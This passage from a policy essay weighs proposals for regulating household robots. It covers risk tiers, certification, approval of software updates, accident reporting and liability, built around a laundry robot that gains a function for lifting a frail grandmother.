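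The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but President Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them. A company that sells robots nationwide therefore has to prepare for state rules that may not last.

The lifting update could probably reach the grandmother without any official reviewing it. The main exception would be if the maker sold the robot as a patient lift, which the FDA regulates. Otherwise, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could seek a recall, most likely after someone had been hurt.

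### Sorting robots into tiers

Ingold proposes to sort robots into risk tiers by physical ability and setting, with stricter requirements for each higher tier. Smart speakers and fixed cameras carry low risk. Robots that move but have no working arms, such as vacuum cleaners and delivery robots, carry moderate risk. A home robot that uses its arms and hands autonomously is high-risk, and a humanoid that cares for old people, children or patients is in the highest tier.

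A maker can describe a robot's purpose vaguely, but it can't hide the fact that the robot has arms. The laundry robot would count as high-risk from the day the family bought it, so somebody would have had to assess what a machine with hands might do near people. The update would move it into the highest tier only if a living room with a frail grandmother in it counted as a care setting. The maker can't know who lives in each home, and the robot becomes more dangerous when the grandmother moves in, even without an update.

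Ingold concedes that some lines will feel arbitrary, and a few would cause problems. A lifting machine that didn't look human would stay out of the highest tier even if it lifted patients all day, but a humanoid that only brought flowers to a nursing home might be in it. A robot that an employee steers from another city might not count as using its arms autonomously, although it could drop someone just as easily.

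The law would do better to base its strictest limits on functions, such as bearing a person's weight, giving medicine or looking after a child alone. A regulator can usually check whether a robot does one of these things, whatever its shape and whoever is steering it. China may develop some of the tests needed. Its plan for humanoid standards, published in August, includes a method for grading what the robots can do, according to *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意* (周, 2026).

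Perlo and colleagues suggest that governments also consider closing some domains to robots entirely. A permanent ban would need an objection in principle. Closing a whole domain such as childcare would also bar robots from tasks such as washing a nursery's floor.

### Permission for a use or for an update

A government can also license people or companies. According to Perlo and colleagues, the EU requires every drone to have a remote pilot who takes responsibility for the flight, and pilots of autonomous and other high-risk drones must pass theory and practical tests. Few families would take an exam to have a robot do housework. Licences make more sense for companies whose staff steer robots inside other people's homes, because one dishonest operator could see into hundreds of bedrooms. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly makes a company legally responsible while a car drives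 itself.

Perlo and colleagues want compulsory certification for the robots themselves. The maker would publish how it trained the robot, how the robot performed in safety tests and where it is meant to work, and lawmakers could then forbid its use anywhere else. The certifiers would need new skills, since today's consumer laboratories mostly test things like materials and locks. Enforcement is harder in a home, where no inspector will see the robot lift the grandmother, than on a street, where officials and neighbours can see a delivery robot that has strayed outside its permitted area. If the certificate only contained a warning to the family not to use the robot for lifting, it might protect the maker in court more than it protects the grandmother.

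Regulators could deal with the change more directly by approving updates. Ingold would borrow the FDA's method for medical software, in which a maker describes in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the regulator approves this plan, the maker can release any update within it without asking again. Under such a plan, the laundry robot's maker could release an update that improves towel folding, but it would have to apply before releasing one that lets the robot lift a person.

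The weak point is that a robot may gain a new ability as a side effect of another. A vision-language-action model that learns to lift heavier baskets may also become able to lift a person, even if nobody at the company intended that. A regulator would therefore have to test what the updated robot shouldn't do as well as what it should, for instance by asking it in many different ways to pick up a dummy. By the rule of three, 300 refusals in a row would show only that it complies less than about 1 per cent of the time. A runtime monitor that limited its load to 15 kilograms would give better assurance, because the robot could still carry wet washing but couldn't lift an adult, whatever the model's output. The limit wouldn't prevent it from lifting a toddler.

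Approval can also delay repairs. If a company discovers that strangers can take control of its robots, it should be able to send out a correction that day and explain it to the regulator afterwards. But a company could abuse this exception to hide a fault. Perlo and colleagues report that China has made rules on remote software updates for cars partly because such updates can conceal defects.

### Accident reports and liability

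Even a careful test before release will miss rare failures. Suppose 20,000 households each use the lifting function twice a day, and the robot drops someone once in every 100,000 lifts. On average, a single household would see a fall once every 137 years, but across all the households someone would fall every two and a half days. Each family would think it had been unlucky, and only someone who received all the reports would see a pattern.

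Ingold wants makers to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations and unexpected behaviour, and points to American deadlines for other kinds of reports. Employers must report a death at work within eight hours, and a law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It isn't clear which agency would receive reports about home robots. The agency would also need to know how many lifts the robots had performed. Reporting wouldn't have protected the first few people to fall, but it could lead to the function being switched off within weeks.

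After a fall, the possible defendants include the robot's maker, the developer of its AI model, the company that combined them, and the family member who gave a vague order. Under German law, the keeper of a highly automated car is strictly liable for injuries, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the other companies involved. A similar rule for home robots could make the grandmother's family pay for harm caused by an update they hadn't asked for.

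Under Ingold's proposal, a company that followed the safety rules for its tier would pay damages only if the injured person proved negligence, while a company that broke them would be strictly liable. If the maker released the lifting function without approval and the robot dropped the grandmother, she would only have to show that the robot had caused her injury. This would give companies a strong reason to apply for approval.

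But if the maker had followed every rule and the regulator's tests had missed a fault, she would have to prove that the neural network was designed carelessly, which she could hardly do without expensive experts. Most American states already apply strict liability to some product defects, so the proposal could leave her worse off than she is now. The proposal also needs rules for companies to follow, and Ingold accepts that the safety frameworks for such robots are not mature.

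The EU's new Product Liability Directive, by contrast, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects, including those introduced by updates under their control. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The grandmother would still have to show that the robot was defective, though courts can ease that burden when the technology is very complex. Governments that want to reward compliance could lower fines or approve later updates faster, which wouldn't take money from the injured.

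### Is it too soon for rules?

There is a serious case for waiting to regulate. Ingold admits that assessments before sale add costs and could put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries with fewer rules. Perlo and colleagues grant that customers may reward makers of safer robots, and that short battery life and weak hardware limit the harm robots can do for now. Regulation can also harm people by delaying useful robots. A woman who can't get out of her chair may have to wait for her daughter to come home from work, or move into a care home, while a regulator considers a robot that could have helped her.

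Lawmakers may also guess wrong. The EU adopted its duties for high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed them in 2026, shortly before they were due to start, because, Caroli explains, the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not finished. A company that prepared early had spent money getting ready for rules that then changed.

Liu argues for acting sooner because of governance lag, the gap between how fast companies deploy robots and how fast public institutions notice the effects and respond. Liu divides this lag into three parts, mostly with workers in mind. First, governments don't see which tasks robots take over, because employment statistics record whether people have jobs but not what they do in them. Second, once governments do see it, agencies organised around jobs and firms are slow to act. Third, help reaches the workers who lose out long after the robots' owners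 have started to gain.

Liu considers a lag over only when there is a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or money that reaches people. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By this measure, China's announcement has not yet ended the lag over emotional dependence, and the EU's postponement has lengthened the EU's lag.

Liu's title is stronger than the article supports. Liu argues that the lag determines whether anybody can catch harms such as job losses in time, not that it will do more direct harm than job losses. Liu also concedes that general-purpose robots are mostly still in research, pilots or early sales, and that installation and certification costs may slow their spread. If they do, governments have more time than the title implies.

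Under the proposed remedy, large users and suppliers of robots would first report which version of the AI runs where, on which tasks and for how many hours. Certain changes would trigger an official review. In a warehouse, for example, the trigger might be a rise of more than 20 per cent in robots' hours within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. Liu offers these numbers only as an illustration.

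Household reporting would have to be less detailed, since few families would want an official record of when a grandmother gets out of her chair. But a maker could report each month how many robots have the lifting function and how many lifts they performed. An agency would need those totals to make sense of accident reports.

The two sides are arguing over a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest for a government to shape when it is new, but the government doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is difficult to change. This is a reason to prefer rules that are cheap to follow and easy to withdraw, but not by itself a reason to regulate early, because a bad rule can become entrenched too. Ingold points to American drone rules as a case where early regulation let a commercial industry grow.

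Market pressure can reasonably replace rules when buyers can judge safety for themselves. A family can see that a robot tears shirts and warn its friends, so a law on folding laundry is hardly needed. But the family can't detect a fault that makes the robot drop a person once in 100,000 lifts, and a company racing its competitors may prefer not to look for it. Early rules are therefore easiest to justify when they cover the few functions in which a rare failure could maim or kill, and when they require reports that would reveal such failures.

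Under such rules, the family could keep using its robot for laundry while the lifting function stayed locked. The maker would pay for tests that it ought to run anyway. But the grandmother would have to wait for the lifting function, so the regulator should have to decide by a deadline and give reasons if it refuses.
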